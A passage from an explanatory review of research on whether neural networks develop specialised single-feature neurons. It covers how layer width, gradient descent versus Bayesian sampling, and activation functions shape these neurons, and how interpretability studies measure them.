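The right-hand side contains only the signal. A real layer approximates this integral with a finite number of neurons, each acting like a thin rectangle under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the 512 neurons were divided among just four frequencies, and the approximation error was 3–5%. More neurons would give thinner rectangles and a smaller error, although each additional neuron would matter less.

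The phases in that network were not arranged very efficiently. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases had a mean of 0.054 radians (about 3 degrees) and a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly scattered phases would also have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so training had not spaced the phases evenly.

A theorem about a related model supports the same conclusion. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses very wide layers with squared activations, for a class of tasks that includes addition on any clock with an odd number of hours. Each neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency and with any phase on the circle. The coverage calculation therefore applies to frequencies as well as clusters, but two neurons almost never have exactly the same phase. With 11 frequencies,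 the average gap between neighbouring phases at each frequency is about 8 degrees in a layer of 512 neurons and 0.004 degrees in a layer of a million. The neurons therefore form a continuum, and a wide enough layer contains many near-copies.

Neurons are not always equally likely to learn each feature. In a task based on rearranging four objects, the same researchers found that neurons were more likely to learn the more complex features, which have more components and therefore tend to start with more of the neuron's random weight. This imbalance makes it harder for a layer to cover every feature. If each neuron had only a 0.4% chance of learning one of the 25 clusters, instead of 4%, a layer of 100 neurons would miss that cluster 67% of the time. Widening the layer enough to include it would add even more neurons for the common features.

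The number of features a network uses also depends on how it is trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on modular addition with Adam, the usual method, needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with DFC, an alternative learning rule, needed 9.3. The form of the neurons seems to vary less. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that a single frequency with one phase for each of the two inputs describes first-layer neurons well in several kinds of network.

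Similar groups can form in a large language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition. Nearly all the neurons the model used in that layer for calculations with months, weekdays and hours were among these 28. When the researchers set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. Most of the errors involved larger numbers, possibly because the group lacked some neurons whose waves repeat more slowly. The test shows that the other neurons are largely removable for this task, but not whether the 28 could replace one another.

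### Does specialisation reduce the data a network needs?

Specialised neurons can help even if none has a duplicate. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared networks with the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a kernel method that learns which input directions matter but uses the same directions for every input. With one or two clusters, RFM performed about as well as the networks. With 50 clusters, the networks were more accurate when trained on the same amount of data.

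They then proved that the gap can be very large. In this theorem, the first K numbers identify the cluster without noise, and the label is a bounded function of the cluster's predictive number. If the number of examples grows as K⁷, the error of the best-fitting network of limited size shrinks to zero as K increases. RFM keeps a substantial error if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of K, however large. This holds even if RFM starts with the ideal set of directions, because that set gives all K predictive directions equal importance and does not record which one belongs to which cluster.

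The proof needs only a few specialised neurons per cluster. With K clusters, its network has at most about K^(1/8) neurons for each one, which is only ten even for 100 million clusters. These neurons have bends in different places, so they are not copies. The theorem concerns the network that fits the training data best within a limit on its weights, and SGD may not find that network. The theorem probably overstates how much data a network needs, because K⁷ is about six billion examples for 25 clusters and the experiments used 500,000.

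The clusters in the first experiment were also unusually easy to tell apart. Their centres were about 1.4 apart, while the noise in each identifying number had a standard deviation of 0.125. Photographs rarely separate so cleanly, and cars and lorries share features such as wheels, so groups of similar neurons in image networks are likely to be noisier. In the theorem on early training, clusters can overlap, but each still has its own predictive direction. The researchers scored neurons only in networks of one width, so the experiments do not test whether the number of specialised neurons per cluster keeps growing as the layer widens.

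## Does specialisation depend on SGD?

Almost all the networks described so far learned by gradient descent, so their specialised neurons could be a product of the algorithm. One way to test this is to find networks without gradients, by repeatedly drawing every weight at random until the network fits the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies this procedure, called Guess & Check. If car detectors also appear in networks found this way, they do not depend on SGD.

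In the language of Bayesian statistics, the distribution from which one draws the weights is the prior, and the distribution of the settings that pass the check is the posterior:

P(weights | data) ∝ P(weights) × (1 if the network fits the data, 0 if it does not).

A softer version replaces the 1 and 0 with a number that falls smoothly as the error grows.

One can do this literally for a tiny dataset. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) drew two million random settings for a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and kept 8,596 of them, or about 0.4%. For 10,000 pictures with two possible labels, a network that guessed each label independently would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of labelling them all correctly. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, so their chances are better, but still far too low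 for direct sampling. Researchers therefore use approximations, or algorithms that move through the space of weights and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Do SGD and random sampling make the same predictions?

The research behind the 2021 LessWrong exchange compared SGD with random sampling by the predictions of the resulting networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argued that SGD arrives at each function with roughly the same probability as random sampling. If so, networks do well on new examples mainly because most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, and SGD does not need a special bias towards settings that generalise.

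In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it with SGD a million times from different random starts, each time until it classified all 10,000 training images correctly. After each run, they recorded its answers on the same 100 new images. They treated each list of 100 answers as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. A few tens of these functions accounted for 90% of the runs.

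They used a Gaussian process to estimate the posterior. When the hidden layers are infinitely wide, a random network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which one can condition on the training labels with ordinary matrix algebra. A million samples from the estimated posterior produced largely the same functions as SGD. The 913 functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples, and each function's probabilities under SGD and the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The SGD networks made slightly more errors on the new images, averaging 1.88% compared with 1.61% for the posterior samples.

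Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing and for a network that classified film reviews. They also found smaller differences that depended on the training algorithm and settings such as the batch size.

This is good evidence about the predictions of wide networks on small two-class tasks, but it contains no information about their neurons. A layer with one detector and a layer with 1,000 copies of it can give the same 100 answers, and the comparison would then treat them as the same function. The Gaussian process describes only the outputs, so it has no neurons to inspect.

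### Hidden weights in an infinitely wide sampled network

The participant who defended this research on LessWrong expected the hidden layers of a very wide sampled network to differ from random ones, while interstice expected no difference. Hron and colleagues had already proved interstice right for the usual scaling, in which the output is multiplied by 1/√N. They showed that as the width grows, the posterior distribution of any fixed set of weights converges to the prior, except for the constant added to the output. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers with Gaussian priors.

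For example, a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons can raise its output by 1 if every output weight, with a typical size of 1, shifts by 0.01 in a helpful direction, because the total change is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The squared shifts add up to 1, so under a bell-curve prior they reduce the probability only to about e^(−1/2), or 0.6, of its original value. The output weights can already fit the data using the random hidden neurons, so conditioning on the data barely changes the hidden weights.

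If a single detector had to produce the whole change, its output weight times its activity would have to be 100, because the factor 1/√N is 0.01. If its activity equals the length of its input weights, the most probable way to reach 100 is for the output weight and the activity both to be 10. This multiplies the prior probability by e^(−100), or about 10⁻⁴³, so sampling will practically never find that solution.

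This calculation closes a gap in the theorem, which describes a fixed set of neurons while the layer grows around them. If three neurons out of N were special, the probability that any particular neuron was one of them would be only 3/N, so they would not show up in the limit. Hron and colleagues warn that we can learn little about finite networks from the theorem. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) uses a related result about all the weights at once. After a change of variables, their joint posterior approaches independent standard normal distributions as the width grows, which should make very wide networks easier to sample.

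A sampled network whose hidden layer stays random can also predict worse. Alexander and colleagues studied networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. All rows of such a matrix are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, if a rank-one matrix has the first row (1, 2) and its second row begins with 3, the next entry must be 6. The network represents the matrix as a product of its weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them.

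They proved that, for linear neurons and for activation functions such as tanh, Guess & Check gets worse as the network gets wider. In the limit it does no better than a random network that ignores the training data. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent does well on such problems. In the linear case, Guess & Check fails because each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden neurons, and with infinitely many neurons the entries become independent and normally distributed. Knowing that three entries are 1, 2 and 3 then reveals nothing about the fourth, although the low rank determines it.

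Depth had the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with normalised weights, Guess & Check improves as layers are added, until its reconstruction is perfect. The evidence for ordinary networks is mixed. According to Alexander and colleagues, Chiang and co-workers found that Guess & Check matched gradient descent and improved with width, whereas Peleg and Hein attributed those results to confounding factors and found that Guess & Check did worse, especially in wide networks.

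### Three classes and 500 neurons

The calculation with the lone detector depends on scaling the network's output by 1/√N. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) sampled networks with outputs scaled by 1/N instead and found specialised neurons.

They chose a bell-curve prior, which acts like weight decay because it makes large weights improbable. With a 1/N factor, the output weights would tend to grow with the number of training examples, P, and so undo the scaling. The researchers prevented this by shrinking the prior variance of the output weights as P grows. In a network with one hidden layer, that variance is 1/P, so with 500 examples the penalty on a squared output weight is 500 times as large as with a variance of 1. They then sampled networks that fit the training data almost exactly, so the prior alone determined which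 of these networks were more probable.

Their analysis rests on two definitions. A neuron's code is the set of classes that activate it, and a layer's coding scheme is the collection of codes found among its neurons. The scheme turned out to depend on the activation function:

| Activation function | Coding scheme | Neurons that distinguish the classes | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (no threshold) | Graded | All, each to a different degree | Spread along a bell curve |
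| S-shaped | Redundant | Large groups that share a code | One of a few values |
| ReLU | Sparse | A handful of outliers | Very large for the outliers, small and equal for the rest |

The clearest example is an artificial task with three classes. Half the examples belong to class A, a quarter to B and a quarter to C. The inputs are all perpendicular to one another and the labels are random, so the network can only memorise each example's label. For the S-shaped and ReLU networks, the layer had N = 500 neurons and there were P = 500 examples.

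In the ReLU network, three neurons came to perform the task. One responded to A, one to B and one to C, each with a positive output weight for its own class and negative ones for the others. The other 497 neurons were idle. They had nearly the same output weights as one another, and their responses depended little on class.

The theory behind this result describes the limit in which N and P grow together. The number of outliers stays fixed, while the activity and output weight of each grow in proportion to √N. Their product grows as N, which exactly offsets the factor 1/N, so a single outlier can still change the output by order 1. The activity and output weight of every other neuron stay of order 1, so each contributes only about 1/N, and deleting one would hardly matter. √N is about 22 with 500 neurons and 1,000 with a million, and at either width deleting an outlier would remove most of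 the signal for its class.

Describing the layer as a smooth distribution of neurons would miss these three, because their share of the layer shrinks to zero as the layer widens.

In the S-shaped network, most neurons instead responded to two classes. They formed three large groups, which responded to A and B, to A and C, or to B and C. A small fourth group responded to all three classes. Neurons within a group had the same output weights and the same average response, so they were near-copies in how they responded to the classes. They weren't exact copies, because each neuron's activity also varied individually from one example to the next.

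None of these neurons responded to only one class, although 500 neurons were available for three classes. The reason therefore cannot be a shortage of neurons, as it is in superposition. Whether a neuron looks monosemantic can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers in the training labels. The target output was 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for the others. When the researchers lowered the 0.5 to 0.1, the layer contained all six codes with one or two classes, including neurons for A alone, B alone and C alone. At 0.3 there were no neurons for B alone or C alone, and at 0.4 there were none for A alone either.

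The sampled scheme used four codes, although three would have been enough. The theory allows three-code schemes, but their probability relative to the four-code scheme shrinks exponentially as the layer widens.

For linear neurons, van Meegen and Sompolinsky used 200 examples and a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Every neuron in the last hidden layer responded to the classes to some degree. The strength of the responses followed a bell curve, with no outliers or separate groups.

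### Why the activation function decides

Comparing squared weights explains much of the difference between S-shaped and ReLU neurons. Suppose a layer of 500 neurons must output 1 for some class. Because the output is the sum of each neuron's activity times its output weight, multiplied by 1/N, these products must add up to 500.

If all 500 neurons share the work, each can have activity 1 and output weight 1, so the squared output weights add up to 500. The activity of an S-shaped neuron cannot exceed 1, so a lone one would need an output weight of 500, which squared is 250,000. The prior makes that solution extremely improbable. A lone ReLU neuron can have a higher activity, so its activity and output weight can both be √500. Their squares are then 500 each, the same as the totals for the 500 neurons that share the work.

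So the prior's penalty alone does not rule out either arrangement for ReLU, just as ordinary weight decay does not distinguish one strong neuron from many weak copies. The arrangement that random sampling finds also depends on how many weight settings produce each one. The outliers plausibly appear because, when a few neurons fit the labels, the weights of all the others can vary freely, whereas in a shared solution every neuron must align with the classes.

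Linear neurons have the same tie, but one can also mix them and their output weights, as with the squared neurons of Bocchi and colleagues, without changing the output or the total penalty. A solution with one active neuron is therefore exactly as probable as any particular mixture of it, and almost all mixtures spread the classes over the whole layer. The threshold in a ReLU neuron breaks this equivalence, because the mixed neurons would no longer switch on and off for the same inputs.

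Chance still determines which ReLU neurons become outliers, since swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. But once sampling had settled, both the outliers and the neurons with S-shaped activations in the last hidden layer kept their roles. In a network with two hidden layers and S-shaped activations, neurons in the first layer kept exchanging codes during sampling, while the layer's overall coding scheme stayed the same. A researcher tracking one of these neurons would see its role change even though the network had learned nothing new.

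### What a kernel cannot show

Researchers often study a layer through its feature kernel F, which is the product of each neuron's activities on two inputs, averaged over the layer's neurons. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that this average hides the coding scheme.

Consider 500 neurons and two classes. In one layer, each class activates a single neuron, with an activity of √250, or about 15.8. In another, each class activates its own half of the layer, with an activity of 1. For two inputs from the same class, the kernels are

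F = (1/500) × √250 × √250 = 0.5 for the single neurons,

F = (1/500) × 250 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 for the two halves.

In both layers, F is 0 for inputs from different classes, because no neuron responds to both inputs. The two kernels are therefore identical, although the first layer has two specialised neurons and 498 idle ones, and the second has 250 copies of each detector. If the activities in the first layer were not larger, the kernels would differ only by a constant factor.

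The sampled networks behaved in the same way. On a task with two classes, networks with linear, S-shaped and ReLU activations had similar kernels, with high values for pairs of inputs from the same class, but their individual neurons looked completely different.

Much of the theory of wide networks is therefore of limited use for this question. A change in F proves that a layer has learned something, and Yang and Hu used it for that purpose, but it does not show whether three neurons or three hundred carry the new feature. Neither does any similarity measure computed only from F. Telling these cases apart requires examining the neurons themselves or deleting some of them.

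### From random labels to digits and photographs

Networks cannot generalise from random labels on unrelated inputs, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky also sampled networks that classified the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, with 100 neurons per hidden layer and 100 training images. The coding schemes were the same as before. The ReLU network again had three outliers, one for each digit, which also responded to the correct digits in new images. The groups in the S-shaped network also persisted on new images, except for some difficult ones.

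All three kinds of network made smaller errors than the corresponding Gaussian process, which relies on random features. Most of the improvement came from less variation between sampled networks. The average prediction over many samples was not much better than with random features, and for linear networks it was exactly the same. Specialised neurons did little to improve accuracy in these small networks, which agrees with the LessWrong participant's view that features matter less for generalisation than their prominence suggests. The researchers note that a larger benefit may require deeper or more structured networks.

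The published results for photographs cover only S-shaped neurons. With 100 grey-scale training images from three classes of CIFAR-10, the layer had a redundant code on the training images but not on new ones, and the predictions were almost random. A larger network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, was trained on all 50,000 training images and all ten classes. It classified 45% of new images correctly, against 10% for guessing, and its codes carried over to new images to varying degrees. The result most relevant to the car detector, a few outliers among many idle ReLU neurons, has therefore been shown only on artificial data and three digits.

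### How close does ordinary training come?

The sampled networks are typical of the solutions, but gradient descent may reach atypical ones. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested this by comparing plain gradient descent with Langevin dynamics on the three-class task, using 100 neurons, 100 examples and the same penalties. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step and, if run long enough with small steps, samples from the posterior.

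With S-shaped neurons, both methods reached the redundant code, although gradient descent from some starting points left a few neurons with a different code. With ReLU neurons, both methods first produced a code that involved many neurons. Under Langevin dynamics, the network stayed close to a perfect fit while the penalty slowly fell, and the code became sparser until only three outliers remained. Plain gradient descent also made the code sparser, but less so than Langevin dynamics from every starting point the researchers tried. They suspect it got stuck in local minima, which it could not leave without noise.

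SGD has its own noise because each step uses a random batch. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise had a constant strength and were equally strong in every direction. But the noise disappears if a network fits every training example exactly, because the error gradient is then zero for every batch. The ReLU network under Langevin dynamics became sparse mostly after it had come close to a perfect fit, when SGD would have little noise. This suggests that SGD would behave more like the noiseless version.

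This may help explain why Goldt and colleagues found that ReLU students trained by SGD tended to share the work among their neurons when both layers learned. It also fits the finding by Jarvis and colleagues that the starting weights can reverse such outcomes. Gradient descent can preserve an advantage that a neuron had at the start, whereas the starting weights no longer affect a sampler once it has run long enough.

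Such clear coding schemes also appeared without noise, so noise is probably not the main reason they had gone unnoticed. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think the crucial ingredient is the penalty on the output weights, which grows with the size of the dataset and is 100 times as strong for 50,000 examples as for 500. As far as they know, engineers do not commonly adjust regularisation this way, so an ordinary image network may not have the same coding schemes.

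The results support each side of the 2021 dispute under different conditions. interstice was right that an infinitely wide sampled network with the usual scaling learns no features in its hidden layers. But with 1/N scaling and a suitable prior, random sampling also produces feature neurons, so the participant was right that they need not be peculiar to SGD. The ReLU network even resembles a case the participant mentioned only as an exception, in which a few neurons act as detectors and the many others add nothing to the task. Sampling produced that pattern more fully than gradient descent did.

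The three outliers are still very different from the car detector in InceptionV1. They respond to the labels the network was trained on, whereas the car detector is in a middle layer and uses simpler features such as wheels. The artificial task has no such intermediate features, so it cannot show whether random sampling would find a wheel neuron.

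## Do narrow networks have clearer feature neurons than wide ones?

The participant in the 2021 exchange expected car detectors in narrower networks, but superposition suggests that wider layers should have cleaner ones. Several groups have compared neurons in networks of different widths, with conflicting results.

### Single neurons and whole layers at two widths

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, obtained the most direct evidence for the participant's prediction. They trained convolutional networks with a narrow or a wide last hidden layer and chose tasks on which both did about equally well:

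| Training images | Narrow layer | Wide layer | Accuracy, narrow | Accuracy, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20 neurons | 2,048 neurons | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| MNIST digits, shifted sideways | 20 neurons | 2,048 neurons | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64 neurons | 2,048 neurons | 83% | 82% |

For CIFAR-10, they widened the earlier layers in proportion as well.

To see what single neurons respond to, they picked neurons at random and generated an image for each by adjusting pixels. For the layer as a whole, they made an activation atlas. Each training image produces a list of activities in the layer. A program places similar lists close together on a flat map, divides the map into a 15 × 15 grid, and averages the lists in each square. They then generated an image to match each average. If a layer has a distributed code for cars, no single neuron's image should look like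 a car, but the image for some square of the atlas should.

In the narrow networks, the images for single neurons resembled digits or objects. In the wide networks, these images were much harder to interpret, but the atlas was clear and more detailed than the narrow network's. It had separate areas for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. With shifted digits, each class formed a ring, and the position on the ring matched the size of the shift. On CIFAR-10, the wide layer arranged cars by colour and separated horses facing left from horses facing right, although the labels include neither colour nor direction. The narrow network's atlas did not separate cars by colour.

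The extra detail was useful for other tasks. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to recognise how far a digit had been shifted, froze the hidden layers, and trained a new output layer to recognise the digit itself. All widths did about equally well on the shifts, but wider networks did much better on the digits. The same happened when they trained networks to distinguish aquatic mammals, fish and flowers, and then trained a new output layer to distinguish the 15 kinds within those groups.

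Wide layers therefore keep more information about a picture, but training may not be the reason. The researchers compared the new output layers with a classifier that used raw pixels, and a wide layer of random neurons can also outperform such a classifier. In the digit test, performance rose fastest until the width reached 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, so part of the gain may occur only because narrower layers lose information. The narrower networks in that test were also deeper, to keep the total number of weights about the same.

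### Did the neurons in the wide networks move enough?

The training settings may have kept neurons in the wide networks too close to their random start to become detectors. On CIFAR-10, the step size was 1/n, where n is the width of the last hidden layer. This was about 0.016 for the narrow network (n = 64) and 0.0005 for the wide one (n = 2,048), and both made 100 passes through the data. The starting weights followed a standard scheme. According to Yang and Hu's analysis, a network with this scheme and a step size proportional to 1/n approaches the kernel regime as it gets wider. Each step then changes a neuron's activity by an amount proportional to 1/√n, about 5.7 times smaller in the wide network than in the narrow one.

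On MNIST, the step size was 0.01 at both widths. But the output weights started at a typical size of 1/√n, and the gradient that reaches a hidden neuron is proportional to its output weights, so early in training a neuron in the wide network still moved only about a tenth as far per step as one in the narrow network. The gap could shrink later, as the output weights grew.

The wide networks did not stay entirely random during training. An untrained network of intermediate width produced an atlas with no clusters and no interpretable images, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari expected a network in the kernel regime to look the same. They noted a possible exception, which was that the activities could still change considerably along the few directions that the output layer uses. With ten classes, there are at most ten such directions. johnswentworth raised a similar exception on LessWrong.

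Images of similar colour lay close together on the map even in the untrained network, so the car colours are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. A wide layer may separate cars by colour because its random neurons preserve colour, whereas a narrow layer has to discard colour to have enough capacity for the classes.

### Could the sample have missed the detectors?

Even if the wide networks did contain detectors, a random sample of neurons could easily miss them. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 neurons are clear detectors. A random sample of 50 would then miss all of them about 61% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, a researcher would have to inspect nearly 300 neurons.

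Gilboa and Gur-Ari had a further reason to think that the code was distributed. Activity in the wide layers was not sparse, so an image activated many neurons. This is evidence against a layer in which a few detectors respond and the rest stay silent. However, useless neurons can also be active, as Wang's example with eight neurons showed. Activities alone therefore cannot distinguish a distributed code from a few detectors surrounded by such neurons, but deleting neurons would.

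The image-generation method may also have put the wide layers at a disadvantage. It scored an image partly by how closely the whole layer's activity matched a pattern in which only the chosen neuron was active. An image that isolates one neuron out of 20 is probably easier to find than one that isolates one out of 2,048, especially if the wide layer contains near-copies of the neuron. The search could therefore account for some of the images' strange appearance.

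### A comparison across 16 layers

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, tested larger networks and looked at more than the last layer. They had found that many neurons in wide networks are removable or redundant, and asked whether this makes the neurons harder to interpret. They compared a ResNet18 at a quarter of its usual width with one at four times that usual width, and a quarter-width Inception-v3 with a full-width one. All four classified ImageNet photographs.

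The researchers randomly chose eight neurons from the narrow network and eight from the wide one in each of 16 layers or groups of layers, then generated an image that strongly activated each neuron. They measured each image's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is lower for smoother images. They treated smoother images as easier to interpret. They repeated the measurement after converting the images into spatial frequencies. For each layer, they shuffled the images between the two networks 100,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference between the networks as large as the one they measured.

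Counting the layers in which chance would produce so large a difference in either direction less than 5% of the time gives:

| Measurement | Narrow network smoother | Wide network smoother | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5 layers | 2 layers | 9 layers |
| Frequencies | 2 layers | 2 layers | 12 layers |

With 16 layers, chance alone would produce about one difference per row. Width therefore seems to affect the images, but not always in the same direction. Casper and colleagues concluded that the evidence slightly favoured clearer neurons in narrow networks, but showed no consistent trend.

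The narrow network's images may be smoother in the late layers. In the pixel measurement, they were smoother by 12–19% on average in the last block of ResNet18 and in the last three modules of Inception-v3, but the frequency measurement confirmed the difference only in ResNet18. Gilboa and Gur-Ari looked only at the last hidden layer, so their result could be a property of late layers and not of whole networks.

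Smoothness is also a poor measure of clarity. A detailed picture of a car has a higher total variation than a blurred patch of colour, so a clear car detector could score worse than a neuron that responds to the blurred patch.

### Counting detectors as a layer widens

Another way to judge a neuron is to compare its activity with labels that people have drawn on photographs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. For each channel of a convolutional layer, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active. They then measured how well the marked area matched the labelled area for each concept, using the intersection over union:

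IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both).

A neuron counted as a detector if its IoU with some concept was above 0.04. The number of unique detectors was the number of different concepts that at least one neuron detected, so ten car detectors counted as one unique detector.

Their width experiment used AlexNet, a 2012 image network, trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. The wider layer had many more detectors and many more unique ones, although the network's accuracy fell by 0.5%. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts.

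In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the experiment by also tripling the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. This network was about 0.5% more accurate than the standard one and again had many more unique detectors in its last convolutional layer.

These results contradict the idea that widening a layer removes its feature neurons, and they show that the number of different features can level off while the number of neurons keeps growing. The researchers suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts may help it to recognise scenes. If the number of useful concepts is limited, most of the neurons beyond the first 768 must either detect the same concepts as other neurons or match no labelled concept. Some duplication is common even at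 normal width. In one standard AlexNet, 81 of the 256 neurons detected objects, but together they detected only 40 kinds of object.

Whether the widest layer is clearer depends on whether one counts unique concepts in total or per neuron. If the total is the same at 768 and 2,048 neurons, the number per neuron falls by about 63%. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between kinds of network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found the most unique detectors in a ResNet, but the most relative to the number of neurons in a VGG network.

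### How reliable are the detector counts?

When Bau and colleagues widened the layer from 256 to 768 neurons, they also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, averaged each channel's activity over the whole picture, and connected these averages directly to the output. Each neuron's average then counts for or against a kind of scene, which may itself encourage neurons to become object detectors. Comparing 768, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons isolates the effect of width better, and the number of unique concepts hardly changed over that range.

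A larger layer also has more chances to match a concept by luck, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their count may favour large networks. If each neuron had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a particular concept by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 23% in a layer of 256 neurons, 54% in a layer of 768, and 87% in a layer of 2,048. But the count did not keep rising beyond 768 neurons, as it should have if luck explained most of the increase.

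*Network Dissection* makes a stronger argument that the match between neurons and human concepts is not luck. It replaced the activities of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures came from a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same output. Yet the mixtures had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original neurons, so the individual neurons matched human concepts much better than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

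That test would be a good check on Gilboa and Gur-Ari's conclusion. If a wide layer's code is fully distributed, its neurons are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them, so a rotation should leave the number of detectors about the same. If the layer contains a few real detectors, the rotation should destroy them.

A match with a concept is still weak evidence of a clean detector. When the marked and labelled areas are equally large, an IoU at the threshold of 0.04 means that they share less than 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that, even in the ResNet, only a small fraction of neurons pass this threshold and only about a quarter of the concepts match any neuron. It also argues that a match does not show that the network uses the neuron to represent that concept. The count also does not measure whether a neuron is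 monosemantic. If a neuron matches several concepts, the method keeps only the best match, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can count as a detector, just like one that responds only to cars.

### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a neuron more. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 neurons from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses.

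Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The models included ResNet-50 and its wider version, WideResNet-50. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an older network. The researchers had expected larger models to be easier to interpret, partly because a model with more neurons has less need for superposition.

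These scores overstate how well people understood the neurons, because the two photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the difference in activation slightly smaller for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. They also found no meaningful relationship between how few images a neuron responds to and how easy it is to interpret. This weakens any inference from how sparsely a neuron responds to how clear it is.

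Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, so they could score every neuron instead of a sample. All 835 models they scored had average scores in a middle range, with larger differences only among the best and worst models, according to the Brendel Group's project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

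These averages may hide a real effect of width. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the choice test but replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it, so participants should have had to guess. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating pictures. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but it was only 23 percentage points above its baseline from the repeated test, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own. ResNet-50 and its wider version nearly tied, and subtracting their baselines could likewise reveal a difference in favour of either one.

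Colin and colleagues' own experiment avoids the problem by asking people to click where in a new photograph a feature appears, or to describe the feature in words. It examined directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons. Two of its models were standard classifiers of different sizes, with widths of 384 and 768:

| Measure | Width 384 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of clicks (chance is 50) | 80.3 | 86 |
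| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 |
| Match between descriptions and images | 0.274 | 0.273 |

The wider model's features were at least as easy to interpret on every measure except the last, where the difference was negligible. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits Gilboa and Gur-Ari's atlases, in which a wide layer had clear directions whether or not it had clear neurons.

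### Why scarce neurons lead to mixed features

The case for wider layers rests on a simple trade-off. Suppose a layer has two neurons but the task involves three features: cars, dogs and chairs. The layer could represent cars and dogs with one neuron each and ignore chairs. It could also let a car activate the first neuron, a dog the second, and a chair both. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activities, the next layer can recover all three features:

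car = max(0, a₁ − a₂), dog = max(0, a₂ − a₁), chair = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1).

This works as long as a picture contains only one of the three, but a car and a dog together would look like a chair. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%, while ignoring chairs would cause an error in 1%. Sharing is therefore better, but it makes both neurons polysemantic. With a third neuron, each feature could have its own, and the interference would disappear.

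Nelson Elhage and co-workers studied this trade-off in 2022 by training very small networks to compress lists of artificial features. Sharing was worthwhile when features were rare, because rare features seldom interfere. That year, Adam Jermyn and co-workers looked for ways to make such networks less polysemantic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report in *Unboxing the Black Box* that adding neurons to a layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation.

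A shortage of neurons can lead them to share features, but it does not make every neuron mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes layers with more features than neurons in which some neurons still represent a single feature and the rest share the remaining features. Having plenty of neurons does not guarantee that each one represents a single feature either, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky's S-shaped network showed.

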